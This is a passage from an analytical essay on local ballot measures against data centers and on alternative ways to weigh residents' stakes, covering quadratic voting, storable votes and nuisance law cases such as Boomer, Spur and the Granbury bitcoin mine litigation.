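Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. According to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026), the measure would have required large developments, including data centers, to go through an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve them. It would not have banned data centers or affected the Applied Digital one already under construction there. The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure because he thought the requirements would cost too much for such a small city and could affect other businesses. Residents who had pushed for it blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Residents could dislike data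 centers and still side with the mayor, so the result is weak evidence that the town wants more of them.

### Whether voters know enough

One objection to these votes is that voters barely understood what they were deciding. A CBS News poll from June 2026 found that many Americans know little about data centers. A resident who overestimates how much water a facility uses may vote to give up tax revenue for no good reason.

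Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize the petition in Upper Sandusky, gives some evidence on the other side. She told the Ohio Capital Journal that people there already knew about the issue and that the main challenge was reaching them in time to sign. But she is a campaigner, and people can know about a dispute without knowing how a data center would affect the local grid.

A better reply is that voters' lack of knowledge is no reason to weigh intensity instead, because people who feel strongly about a data center may be just as wrong about it as people who feel mildly. Letting officials decide helps with technical questions, such as how much new transmission capacity a site needs, but they have no special knowledge of how much residents value a quiet evening. Some of the public's ignorance also comes from nondisclosure agreements, which weakens the complaint that the public is uninformed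 when it comes from officials who signed them.

How much voters' ignorance matters depends on whether they make different mistakes or the same one. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each of 1,001 voters independently has a 52% chance of choosing it. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, because errors mostly cancel out. If each voter has only a 48% chance, the majority will be right about 10% of the time. Voters who have all seen the same misleading post aren't independent, so a large majority doesn't guarantee that they have the facts right.

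The objection therefore seems strongest against permanent bans. People in Monterey Park may learn that a newer kind of data center is quieter or uses less water, but they would need another citywide vote to allow it. A six-month moratorium like those in Maine does less harm if voters turn out to be mistaken, and it gives them time to find out. Harwood's proposed review would also have given residents more information about each project, but they rejected it.

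### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

The other main objection, from Dahl, is that a vote count doesn't measure how much each side cares. This is true, but the larger the majority, the more strongly the minority has to care, relative to the majority, to outweigh it. For total welfare to favor building, the average supporter would have to care more than 4 times as much as the average opponent in Wilmington, about 3.3 times as much in Upper Sandusky and twice as much in Piqua. So someone who wants to overrule a lopsided vote on grounds of intensity needs evidence that the minority cares much more than the majority.

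Such a difference sometimes exists, as with the farmer who would gain $10 million by selling to a developer. Defenders of majority rule must then argue from equal standing rather than claim that the vote maximizes total welfare.

Voting also partly reflects how strongly people feel, because those who care more are more likely to turn out. That effect was probably weaker in Ohio in November, when record numbers came to vote in the other contests on the ballot too. The recall in Piqua is better evidence of strong feeling. Voters there could have banned future data centers without removing any commissioners, but they removed three.

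A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show which terms would have changed people's minds. Huffman said she didn't oppose AI or development in general, and that there would probably have been less opposition if the industry had treated communities more fairly from the start. The day after the election, an industry group published a pledge by several developers to be more open, invest locally and avoid straining power and water supplies. The November results don't show how many opponents the same pledge would have won over a year earlier. Perry's vote is more informative about terms because residents endorsed a specific condition.

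### Whether these communities are typical

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 results by mid-November went against data centers. The places that voted are not a random sample, because a town that is content with its data center has no reason to hold a vote. A question often reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed something nearby and enough people are angry enough to collect signatures.

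State law adds to this selection. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, 23 states allow citizen-initiated ballot measures, so opponents elsewhere may lack that route. Half of the November measures were in Ohio, and Wilmington's four rezonings were counted separately although they reflect the opinion of one town. All seven Illinois measures were non-binding. Most data centers in development around the country have never faced a public vote.

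Still, selection probably doesn't explain the direction of the results. A Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found 71% of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new construction, which is close to the margins in several of the towns that voted. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, reports that those moratoriums predated the election, so opposition was not confined to the 18 communities with a measure on the ballot. Supporters of data centers also put some of the questions to voters. In Wilmington, city leaders asked for approval and lost by about 4 to 1. Most Ohio towns would probably have voted the same way, perhaps by smaller margins. This is harder to argue for states with few measures and no comparable poll.

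## The case for counting how strongly people feel

Majority rule ignores how much each voter has at stake, and Posner and Weyl (2015) argue in *Voting Squared* that a good decision rule has to account for it. In their example, 10,000 people value a public park at $100 each, while 11,000 others would each be $2 worse off with it. The majority votes the park down, which saves them $22,000 in total and deprives the others of $1 million.

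Posner, a law professor, and Weyl, an economist, don't think it helps much if different groups take turns losing. They imagine a series of projects that each benefit two groups by 100 apiece and harm a third by 300. A majority approves every project, but each one lowers the groups' total by 100, so over time everybody gets poorer.

This argument assumes that total welfare is the goal, so it doesn't answer Waldron's point about equal standing.

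### What a vote count reveals about total welfare

A defender of majority rule might reply that the vote usually picks the option with the higher total well-being. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato has called this a mild assumption. The economist Charles Manski is less hopeful in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024). He assumes that everyone votes, that each person votes for whichever option leaves them better off, and that well-being can be compared between people on a scale from 0 to 1. An official knows how well off residents are now and how they voted on a data center, but not how well off they would be with it.

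Suppose everyone in a town now scores 0.4, and 30% vote to build. The supporters must expect to end up somewhere between 0.4 and 1, and the opponents somewhere between 0 and 0.4. The average score with the data center therefore lies between

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The present average of 0.4 is inside that range. Manski proves that this happens whenever the vote is not unanimous, even if it is lopsided. Such a vote narrows the possibilities but never shows which option has the higher total.

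The official still has to choose, and one cautious method is minimax regret, which means picking the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. Rejecting the data center could forgo a gain of 0.18 (0.58 − 0.4), and building it could cause a loss of 0.28 (0.4 − 0.12), so she should reject it. If residents score only 0.2 now, the range runs from 0.06 to 0.44. Rejecting could then forgo 0.24 and building could lose only 0.14, so she should build, even though 70% voted against it. Manski shows that under this method the choice always depends on whether the share voting in favor is larger than the present average score. If it is, she should build. A lower present score therefore favors building, because residents who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain.

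No county could easily apply this threshold. There is no agreed 0-to-1 scale for residents' lives, and the calculation allows for the possibility that a data center would give every supporter the best life imaginable. In Wilmington, where about 20% voted in favor, the threshold would have justified the rezonings only if the average resident scored below 0.2, which seems unlikely. Manski's negative result is more useful, because it means that anyone who cares about the total needs to know something about how strongly people feel.

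### Putting a price on votes

Posner and Weyl point out that Spartan assemblies had a crude way of measuring how strongly people felt. They decided by shouting, while judges shut in a nearby house assessed the noise, so a determined minority could drown out a lukewarm majority. But people can shout about things they barely care about, and a price discourages that kind of exaggeration.

The simplest scheme would sell votes at $1 each. Posner and Weyl use an example with two voters to explain why it fails. Pro would gain $1,000 from a project, and Con would lose $50. Each thinks that one more vote raises their side's chance of winning by one percentage point, so a vote is worth $10 to Pro and 50 cents to Con. Pro buys many votes, stopping only when the next one adds too little to be worth $1, and Con buys none. Forty people like Con would together lose $2,000 from the project, but they would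 still buy no votes.

Under quadratic voting, the price of *v* votes is *v*², so one vote might cost 1 cent, two votes 4 cents, three votes 9 cents and four votes 16 cents. Let *u* be what a voter gains if her side wins, and *p* the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. One more vote is worth *p* × *u* to her. If she already has *v* votes, buying slightly more costs her 2*v* per vote, which is the slope of *v*². She stops buying when the two are equal:

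*p* × *u* = 2*v*, so *v* = (*p* × *u*) / 2.

If everyone has the same *p*, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to *u*. Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, so the total number of votes is proportional to the total stakes.

In the invented town, suppose everyone thinks *p* is 1 in 5,000. Another vote is then worth 2 cents to an opponent with $100 at stake, so she buys one. It is worth 8 cents to a supporter with $400 at stake, so he buys four. The project passes by 1,200 votes to 700, and total welfare rises by $50,000. If each opponent instead stands to lose $200, she buys two votes, and the project fails by 1,400 to 1,200. In both cases the vote chooses the outcome with higher total welfare, and it would for any other value of *p* that everyone shared.

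Posner and Weyl would return the money to voters in equal shares. In the first case, the town collects $55 and sends each resident 5.5 cents. An opponent gets back more than the 1 cent she paid for her vote, but she still loses $100 from the project.

Other pricing rules give different results. If *v* votes cost *v*³, the slope is 3*v*², so the number of votes a person buys is proportional to the square root of *u*. Someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. The table sets the quadratic and cubic prices so that a person with $100 at stake buys one vote.

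| Price | Votes for and against, $100 loss | Votes for and against, $200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 5 cents a vote | Only supporters buy: passes | Only supporters buy: passes |
| Quadratic | 1,200 to 700: passes | 1,200 to 1,400: fails |
| Cubic | 600 to 700: fails | 600 to 990: fails |
| One free vote each | 300 to 700: fails | 300 to 700: fails |
| Option with higher total welfare | Build | Don't build |

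Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price gives the right answer for every combination of stakes, provided that voters agree on *p*, the chance that one more vote would change the outcome. As the price per vote gets closer to constant, the voter with the most intense preference increasingly dominates. As it rises more steeply, people buy closer to the same number of votes, until the system works like an ordinary election.

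### The theorem and its assumptions

That proof takes it for granted that voters agree on *p*. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop this assumption and ask what voters would do if each tried to outguess the others. They still assume a good deal:

- There are only two options.
- Each voter knows her own stake but not anyone else's.
- Every stake comes independently from the same distribution, which has upper and lower limits and which everyone knows.
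- Voters care only about the outcome and what they pay, and they act alone.

Under these conditions, the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Voters don't quite agree on *p*, though. Suppose most people want the project. If they were sure of winning, hardly anyone would buy votes, and one determined opponent could win the election for very little money. In equilibrium, supporters buy just enough votes that overturning the result is worth the money only to the most extreme opponents. Such an opponent could still overturn it, but the chance of this is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

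A town may have enough voters for the theory to apply reasonably well. Posner and Weyl report simulations in which a few dozen voters almost always reach an efficient decision. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) gives a guarantee for a related quadratic mechanism, and the guarantee doesn't assume that the number of voters grows without limit.

The assumption that all stakes come from one distribution is harder to accept in a siting dispute. If the case where the project fails by 200 votes also includes a landowner who would gain $5,000 from it, she can buy 201 votes for about $404, and the project goes ahead although it lowers total welfare by $15,000. People like her are rare in Lalley and Weyl's model, but a rezoning fight nearly always includes one, because the land has an owner who stands to gain. Her neighbors could buy more votes once they knew about her, but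 the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would buy the right number.

The model also leaves out the effort of voting. In the region where a million AI users would each gain $3 from a site and 1,000 neighbors would each lose $2,000, the users have more at stake in total. But a vote is worth a tiny fraction of a cent to each user, and few people would spend even five minutes on that. The neighbors would probably win, so the system isn't much use to heavy AI users. Goodman and Porter (2020) argue in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* that this effort biases quadratic voting toward concentrated interests.

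Posner and Weyl nevertheless propose quadratic voting for referendums, for electing officials and even for legislatures, where members would spend their constituents' money. (They also founded a company to sell the method.) Their main example is Proposition 8, the 2008 measure that banned same-sex marriage in California by 52% to 48%. They suppose that the supporters who made up the margin, about 8% of voters, would have paid $6,000 each for the ban, while gay and lesbian voters, about 4%, would have paid $20,000 each to stop it. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, each member of the first group buys three votes and each member of the second buys ten, so the smaller group wins. The dollar figures are guesses, based partly on what weddings cost, and different guesses could reverse the result.

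### Storable votes

Storable votes let people show how strongly they feel without spending money. Each voter gets some extra votes and can save them for the issues that matter most to her. *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2005) adapts the idea to a ballot with several unrelated proposals. Each voter casts one regular vote on every proposal and can add bonus votes to any of them. The side with more votes wins. A resident who dreads the data center and barely cares about a library levy would use her bonus votes on the data center.

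A voter with several bonus votes would use them all on one proposal, because in a large electorate two extra votes are about twice as likely to change the result as one. Casella and Gelman therefore suggest giving each voter a single bonus vote with a higher weight, which is simpler and has the same effect. The system resembles cumulative voting, in which people can give several votes to one candidate. American courts have recommended cumulative voting as a remedy where local elections shut out minorities.

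The effect on a siting decision depends on how much the bonus vote counts. If it is worth one regular vote, the 300 supporters in the invented town can reach at most 600 votes and will lose to the 700 opponents. If it is worth two, they can reach 900 and will win if fewer than 100 opponents use their own bonus votes on the data center. In Wilmington, where the split was about 80–20, the bonus would have to be worth more than three regular votes for supporters to win, even if no opponent used one.

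Casella and Gelman's most encouraging result applies when voters split evenly on each proposal but one side tends to feel more strongly. Bonus votes then raise expected welfare no matter how many each voter gets, and the gain persists in large electorates. If neither side tends to feel more strongly, the right number of bonus votes still helps, but the gain fades as the electorate grows. The Ohio votes were lopsided, so this result has little bearing on them.

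Lalley and Weyl object that under storable votes, a voter gives up the same amount for each extra vote on an issue, which they say lets the people who feel most strongly decide the outcome. This objection seems overstated for Casella and Gelman's version, because no voter can cast more than one bonus vote.

### Voice credits

Each voter gets the same number of voice credits, can't transfer them, and spreads them over the questions on the ballot. The number of credits needed on a question is the square of the number of votes cast on it. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting*, a guide from a group that promotes the method, sets the rate at one credit for one vote, four for two and nine for three. Wealth doesn't affect how many votes a person can cast, and a voter gains influence on one question by giving up influence on the others.

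Credits measure how much someone cares about one issue relative to the rest. Suppose two residents would suffer equally from a data center's noise, and each has 100 credits. The first cares about nothing else on the ballot, so she spends all her credits on the data center and gets 10 votes. The second also worries that a school will close, so he spends 50 credits on each question and gets about 7 votes on each. She has more say over the data center, even though the noise would harm him just as much.

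Lalley and Weyl deal with this by assuming that society regards an equal division of credits as fair and defines the best outcome as the one with the highest total value in credits. Someone who thinks a family next to the site has more at stake, across all issues combined, than a family across town doesn't have to accept that definition.

If the data center is the only question, credits don't change the result. Everyone buys 10 votes because there is nothing else to spend credits on, and the project loses by 7,000 to 3,000, the same 70–30 split as before. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) note that in the simplest version, a single credit and a single election amount to ordinary voting. Putting four similar rezonings on one ballot, as Wilmington did, wouldn't help much, because residents who oppose them all and residents who support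 them all would both spread their credits evenly.

Posner and Weyl suggest letting voters save credits for later elections, so that even when a data center is the only question on the ballot, voting on it uses up credits they could have saved. Otherwise the ballot needs other questions that people care about, and whoever picks those questions gains some power over the result. If a city council put the data center on the same ballot as a school closure that mainly worried the project's opponents, those opponents would spend some of their credits on the school and have fewer left to fight the project.

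Georgescu and colleagues also analyze a version in which voters spread their credits over several options and only one wins. A county could use it to choose among two sites, a smaller building, and no data center. They prove that adding a near copy of an existing option doesn't change the winner if people otherwise vote as before, which is useful when a developer helps write the list. But a voter can sometimes get a better result by putting more credits on a compromise than on the option she most wants.

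### Wealth

When votes cost money, rich people can afford more of them. If two neighbors would suffer equally from the noise but one has ten times as much to spend, the richer neighbor may be willing to pay ten times as much for quiet and will then buy ten times as many votes.

Posner and Weyl reply that the rising price makes it very expensive to outvote a crowd. If 1,000 poor people buy one vote each for $1, a rich opponent would have to spend more than $1 million to outvote them. They add that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, that the money goes back to everyone equally, and that wealth already buys influence through lobbying and campaign donations, for which the poor get nothing.

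The comparison with lobbying is persuasive only if buying votes would replace lobbying, and a developer could easily do both. The other replies are weaker when one side is richer than the other, as may happen in a fight over land. Suppose the 300 supporters in the invented town are well-off investors, and a dollar matters only a quarter as much to them as to the 700 opponents. A supporter's $400 gain then matters no more than an opponent's $100 loss, so the town would do better to reject the project. An ordinary vote would reject it, but quadratic voting approves it by 1,200 votes to 700. Posner and Weyl suggest charging people a share of their income instead of a fixed price, which would reduce this distortion. They also suggest using credits, which would remove it but would again require people to vote on several issues.

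### Groups that coordinate

Four votes cost one person 16 cents, but four people can buy one vote each for a total of 4 cents, so anyone who can recruit friends gets votes more cheaply. Georgescu and colleagues point out that self-interested friends won't join if it leaves them paying more than they would have alone. If three of the four would otherwise have bought nothing, somebody has to reimburse them.

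Coordination among people who want the same outcome is a bigger problem. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) shows that if *M* people act in their group's interest, each buys *M* times as many votes, because each now counts the benefit to all the others. In the case where the project fails by 1,400 to 1,200, suppose eight of the 300 supporters agree to act together. Each buys 32 votes instead of 4, at a cost of about $10. The supporters' total rises to 1,424, and the project passes.

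Weyl estimates that three to seven people with extreme preferences might be enough to distort even a statewide vote in California if they agreed to collude, nobody expected it, and they all kept to the deal. He thinks the real risk is smaller, because each member can save money by quietly buying only her usual number of votes. Allowing for this, he estimates that the group would need nearly 100 members. The authorities would be more likely to notice a group that large, and other voters would buy more votes if they suspected one. These are approximations, and Weyl is about 75% confident in the more tentative ones.

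Collusion is harder to detect in a neighborhood than in a secret conspiracy, because residents who oppose a data center often organize openly, and a campaign that urges every member to buy ten votes looks like ordinary politics. Goodman and Porter argue that interest groups would act as if they were colluding even if the law could prevent collusion, because they can spend money on informing their members as well as on votes. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that the advantage of colluding keeps growing with the size of the group. The post also claimed that this advantage levels off under ordinary voting, but the author later withdrew that claim.

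Credits don't solve the problem either. Suppose one voter cares only about stopping the data center, another cares only about saving the library, and each has 100 credits. If they vote separately, each casts 10 votes on their own issue. If they agree to each put 50 credits on each issue, both issues get about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that, in general, two such voters each multiply their voting power by √2.

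Some recent work tries to discount coordinated support. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, studied quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting that the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin used to divide subsidies among projects. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the result. Four donations of $1 earn a project $16, while one donation of $4 earns it $4, before the platform scales the subsidies to fit its budget. Miller and colleagues prove that this formula gives a project too much money when its donors also care about one another's interests. Six of the eight volunteer managers they interviewed complained that the formula favored the most popular projects. Their replacement gives less extra weight to support from donors who are already linked. It did better in simulations, and Gitcoin has since used it in 89%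 of its funding programs, distributing just over $4 million.

A similar discount would be awkward in a siting vote because the people who live next to the site probably know one another, so it would shrink the influence of the residents with the most to lose. It should also reduce the influence of a developer's allies, but only if officials could identify them.

### Beliefs about the odds

Votes match stakes only if both sides have similar beliefs about *p*. In the earlier case, building is the better choice and passes by 1,200 to 700. If opponents think a vote is twice as likely to matter as supporters do, they buy two votes each, and the project fails by 1,400 to 1,200. An organizer who convinced one side that every vote counts might produce that large a difference in beliefs.

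Weyl finds that even perfectly rational voters will disagree somewhat about how close the vote will be. A person who favors the underdog takes her own opinion as a sign that more people share it than outsiders expect, so she expects a closer vote and buys more votes. But the resulting inefficiency stays below 5% in all his examples, on a scale where 0% means always choosing the better option and 100% means always choosing the worse one. Majority rule usually does worse in the same examples.

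Goodman and Porter doubt that beliefs would stay so close. Information takes effort to find, so people get it from organizations on their own side. Small differences between the sides can then cause large losses. Early laboratory experiments are more favorable to Lalley and Weyl, who report that participants bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. But laboratory experiments don't reproduce a dispute in which one group has spent a year in meetings and another has never heard of the project.

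### Complexity

Voters in Trenton, Ohio, voted yes or no on a 25-megawatt limit. Under quadratic voting with money, they would also have had to decide how many votes to buy, with each vote costing more than the last, based on a guess about the chance of a near tie. Hardly anyone could say whether that chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. Software such as RadicalxChange's can do the arithmetic, and the system can still work when people guess badly, if both sides make similar guesses. Casella and Gelman, who put more weight on simplicity, considered letting people split the bonus vote into fractions or cast weaker votes on some proposals, but decided that neither improved results enough to justify the extra complication.

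Complexity also affects whether the losers accept the result. If 300 people outvote 700, the 700 will want to know why, and the explanation depends on a square-root formula. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political decisions until people have tried it more on a smaller scale.

A town could start with an advisory ballot on the terms for a data center, such as noise limits, distance from homes, water use and payments to schools. Residents could divide their credits among these terms, and the results would help an official bargaining with a developer learn which ones they care about most, but not whether they would rather have no data center at all.

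## The case for weighing harm in court: nuisance law

In November 2025, people living near a bitcoin mine outside Granbury, Texas, voted on whether to turn their neighborhood into a city. Texas cities can set noise limits, which counties can't do (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The proposal failed, with 62% of the 138 voters opposed (The Texas Tribune, 2025). But some of the neighbors had also sued the mine, and losing the vote did not end their lawsuits.

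They were suing for private nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use and enjoyment of their land. A single household can bring such a claim. On this view, someone kept awake by a data center has a complaint against its operator, and that complaint is just as valid if a million people enjoy the service. MARA Holdings (2025), the mine's owner, complained in its own lawsuit that "a small group of residents" had sued it twice, but the size of the group is no defense to a nuisance claim.

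### What a neighbor has to prove

The interference must be substantial. A hum that a resident notices only when she listens for it isn't enough, but one that regularly keeps her awake probably is. Courts consider how loud a noise is, how long it lasts and what time of day it occurs.

Courts judge the harm by how an ordinary person in that community would react. In *Rogers v. Elliott*, a Massachusetts case from 1888, a man recovering from sunstroke had convulsions when the church bell across the street rang. The priest refused to stop ringing it, and the court sided with him because the bell would not have harmed an ordinary person. A woman who finds a data center's faint hum unbearable would lose for the same reason if most people could live with it. Courts in nuisance cases therefore weigh harm but deliberately leave out part of what Dahl meant by intensity. This gives plaintiffs less reason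 to exaggerate, since they gain nothing by claiming to be unusually sensitive, but it also means that courts ignore some real suffering.

The interference must also be unreasonable, which depends partly on the place. The same fans might be acceptable beside a freight yard but not beside a pasture.

Finally, courts consider who arrived first. Someone who buys a house next to a noisy plant has "come to the nuisance", and probably pays less for the house because of the noise. Most American courts treat this as one factor rather than an automatic bar to suing, because otherwise the first business in an area could dictate how everyone nearby used their land. This factor rarely helps the developer of a new rural data center, since the neighbors were usually there already.

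### Weighing harm against usefulness

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes American case law in works called Restatements. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Sections 826 to 828 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* deal with intentional interference, which includes noise that an operator knows about and continues to make. Under section 826, the interference is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct. Sections 827 and 828 list the factors for weighing each.

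| Gravity of the harm (section 827) | Usefulness of the conduct (section 828) |
|---|---|
| How extensive the harm is, and of what kind | |
| The social value of the use that it disrupts | The social value of the conduct's main purpose |
| Whether that use suits the locality | Whether the conduct suits the locality |
| How hard it would be for the neighbor to avoid the harm | How impractical it would be for the operator to prevent it |

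Heavy AI users count indirectly in the right-hand column, because their demand is part of the social value of running a data center. But the neighbors aren't asking a court to abolish AI, so a developer that wants the court to count everything AI does for everyone overstates its case. If quieter cooling would solve the problem for $5 million, the company saves only $5 million by leaving the noise as it is, and the court should compare that amount with the harm.

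Under an alternative test in Section 826, conduct that is more useful than harmful is still unreasonable if the harm is serious and the operator could compensate everyone affected in this way and continue operating. Enthusiasm for the service does not defeat a claim under this test, and very profitable businesses are especially exposed to such claims.

Together, the two tests can give neighbors a claim whether or not the project could afford to pay for the harm. If the invented town's dollar figures were 100 times larger, each of the 700 opponents would lose $10,000, which a court might well call serious. The project would gain $12 million and do $7 million of harm. Its usefulness would outweigh the harm, but it could pay the $7 million and still come out ahead, so the neighbors would win under the alternative test. If each opponent lost $20,000 instead, the harm would be $14 million, which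 the project couldn't afford to pay. The neighbors would then win under the main test, because the harm would outweigh the usefulness. Not every state accepts the alternative test, and where courts reject it, neighbors of a useful enough project may get nothing.

### *Boomer*: the plant stays and pays

A court that finds a nuisance still has to choose a remedy. It can order damages (a payment for the harm) or an injunction (an order to stop or limit the activity). New York courts used to grant injunctions almost automatically. In a 1913 case, the state's highest court ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a stream, even though the pollution cost the farmer who sued only about $100 a year.

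The same court changed course in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, where seven landowners complained of dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there, while the trial court had put the landowners' total permanent losses at $185,000. The old rule would have closed the plant. Writing for the majority, Bergan (1970) instead ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages, and let the trial court recalculate the amount. The payment would also prevent later owners of the land from suing over the same pollution.

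Bergan considered giving the company 18 months to fix the problem or close. He thought a solution would have to come from the whole cement industry, and that the threat of closure would mainly push the company to pay more in a settlement. His concern about settlements seems right, because a company might pay millions to save a $45 million plant, but the amount would reflect the neighbors' power to close it rather than how much the dust bothered them.

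Judge Jasen, dissenting, would have given the company the 18 months. He argued that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" for the company's private gain, and that once the company had paid its fee, it would have no further reason to reduce the pollution. Bergan replied that the risk of having to pay would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. They can both be right, because that risk gives a company a reason to make its next plant cleaner, but once the company had paid for the Albany plant's pollution, it owed these neighbors nothing more, however dusty the plant remained. Yearly damages would keep giving the company a reason to reduce the dust, but would require repeated lawsuits.

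### *Spur*: the feedlot leaves and the developer pays

Two years later, the Arizona Supreme Court decided a dispute in which the feedlots had been there before the homes. Cattle feedlots had operated in farmland outside Phoenix since the 1950s. The Del Webb company began building Sun City, a retirement community, nearby in 1959. Spur Industries bought one of the feedlots in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 acres to 114, with room for 20,000 to 30,000 cattle. Webb kept building toward the feedlot, and the lots for sale came within 500 feet of it. Webb claimed that the smell and flies had made 1,300 lots unusable, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co*, a summary for law students.

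The court ordered the feedlot to move for the sake of the people who now lived in Sun City. It also ordered Webb to compensate Spur, because Webb had brought those people there. According to press clippings collected by the Del Webb Sun Cities Museum (2024), the judges found no wrongdoing by Spur and left a lower court to set the amount.

A similar case could arise if a homebuilder put a subdivision beside a data center that had stood for years among warehouses. Following *Spur*, a court might order the data center to reduce its noise or move, and order the homebuilder to pay the cost.

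### Who has to put a price on what

In the same year as *Spur*, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed published *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* in the *Harvard Law Review*. They separated a court's decision in a nuisance case about whether the neighbors or the operator holds the right from its decision about how to protect that right. If an injunction protects the right, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price its holder accepts. If only damages protect it, the other side can take it by paying a price the court sets. In *Boomer*, the court gave the neighbors a right protected by damages, and in *Spur*, the court gave the feedlot one.

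The table applies the four combinations to the invented town at its original scale, treating the 300 supporters as joint owners of the project. They stand to gain $120,000 in total.

| Who holds the right, and its protection | Who must show how much they care | Opponents lose $100 each | Opponents lose $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors, by injunction | Neighbors name a price, and owners decide whether to pay it | Owners can buy consent for $70,000 or more: built | Consent costs at least $140,000: not built |
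| Neighbors, by damages | Owners, by paying or not; the court estimates the neighbors' loss | Owners pay $70,000: built | Owners won't pay $140,000: not built |
| Owners, free to build unless they agree not to | Neighbors, by making an offer; owners name a price | Neighbors would offer at most $70,000: built | Neighbors can offer up to $140,000: not built |
| Owners, by damages | Neighbors, by paying or not; the court estimates the owners' loss | Stopping it costs $120,000: built | Neighbors pay $120,000: not built |

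All four combinations give the result with the higher total welfare. The economist Ronald Coase had argued more generally in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will trade their way to the efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. The combinations differ in who pays, which is most of what the parties are fighting about. The table also assumes that people's willingness to pay equals their willingness to accept, but the two often differ.

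Bargaining among 1,000 people can also fail. Suppose the neighbors can get an injunction and each loses $100 from the project. If 690 of them settle for $100 and the other ten hold out for $6,000 each, consent costs $129,000. That is more than the project is worth to the owners, so they drop it, although it would have left the town better off. If the owners have the right to build, the neighbors must instead pay them not to. Suppose each neighbor loses $200 but 105 of them leave the paying to others. The remaining 595 can raise at most $119,000, just short of what they need.

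Calabresi and Melamed thought such problems were a good reason to use damages when many people are involved. For a data center with hundreds of neighbors, that reasoning favors awarding damages, as the court did in *Boomer*. The company then decides whether the site is worth the cost, and it doesn't need 700 signatures. But the court, rather than the neighbors, estimates what the quiet is worth to them. In the invented town, the owners will build whenever the award is below about $171 per opponent, however much the opponents actually lose.

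### The Granbury bitcoin mine

The Granbury mine holds about 60,000 computers that need cooling day and night. They don't run AI, but the mine's neighbors hear much the same kind of noise as people living near an AI data center. Citizens Concerned About Wolf Hollow, a group of more than two dozen homeowners, sued in state court in October 2024. Its *Verified Petition, Application for Permanent Injunction, and Request for Disclosure* (2024) alleges lost sleep, headaches, hearing loss and vibrations strong enough to shake the liquids on one man's bar cart. The homeowners describe themselves as people "with ordinary sensibilities", as the law requires. The group's founder, Cheryl Shadden, had lived a quarter of a mile from the site for 27 years.

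The two sides disagree about how loud the mine is.

| Source of the measurement | Place | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Shadden's phone, on two nights in 2023 | Her property | 88 decibels |
| County-funded study, October 2024 | Close to the mine | About 60 decibels |
| County-funded study, October 2024 | Neighborhoods within a mile | 35 to 53 decibels |
| Analysis cited on MARA's website | Not specified | 63 to 78 decibels |
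| Danny Lakey, another neighbor, by 2026 | His property, half a mile away | 73 to 78 decibels |

Decibels are logarithmic, so a 20-decibel gap between two readings is a hundredfold difference in sound energy. Different methods may explain some of the disagreement. Shadden's readings use a scale that counts low-pitched sound in full, while the most common scale discounts it, and a phone is not a precise instrument. The county's consultants couldn't confirm that the mine was running normally while they measured. The company's operating records could probably settle much of this, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records.

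MARA says it complies with the law. A constable issued 37 noise citations, but a jury acquitted the plant manager, according to the Dallas Observer's *‘Unbearable’ Noise and Chicken Deaths*. Texas law presumes that noise above 85 decibels is unreasonable once an official has given a warning. But that is a criminal standard, and 75 decibels all night could still be unreasonable to live with. The company has extended a 24-foot wall and replaced 67% of its fans with liquid cooling. Residents argue that the wall made the noise worse.

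The state case has moved slowly. The judge refused to dismiss it, and the residents then asked the court to make MARA turn over data on its equipment and noise, according to *Granbury Residents Demand Answers from MARA’s Bitcoin Mine*, a statement from their lawyers at Earthjustice. MARA asked the Texas Court of Appeals to intervene and lost, in *In Re Mara Holdings, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2025). Other neighbors have sued for money in federal court. In the latest filing, *Plaintiffs’ Original Complaint* (2026), Jeffrey Seider and eight others stress that they bought their homes before the mine arrived. A federal judge combined their suit with two earlier ones in May 2026, when the state case was still pending.

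### Suits against AI data centers

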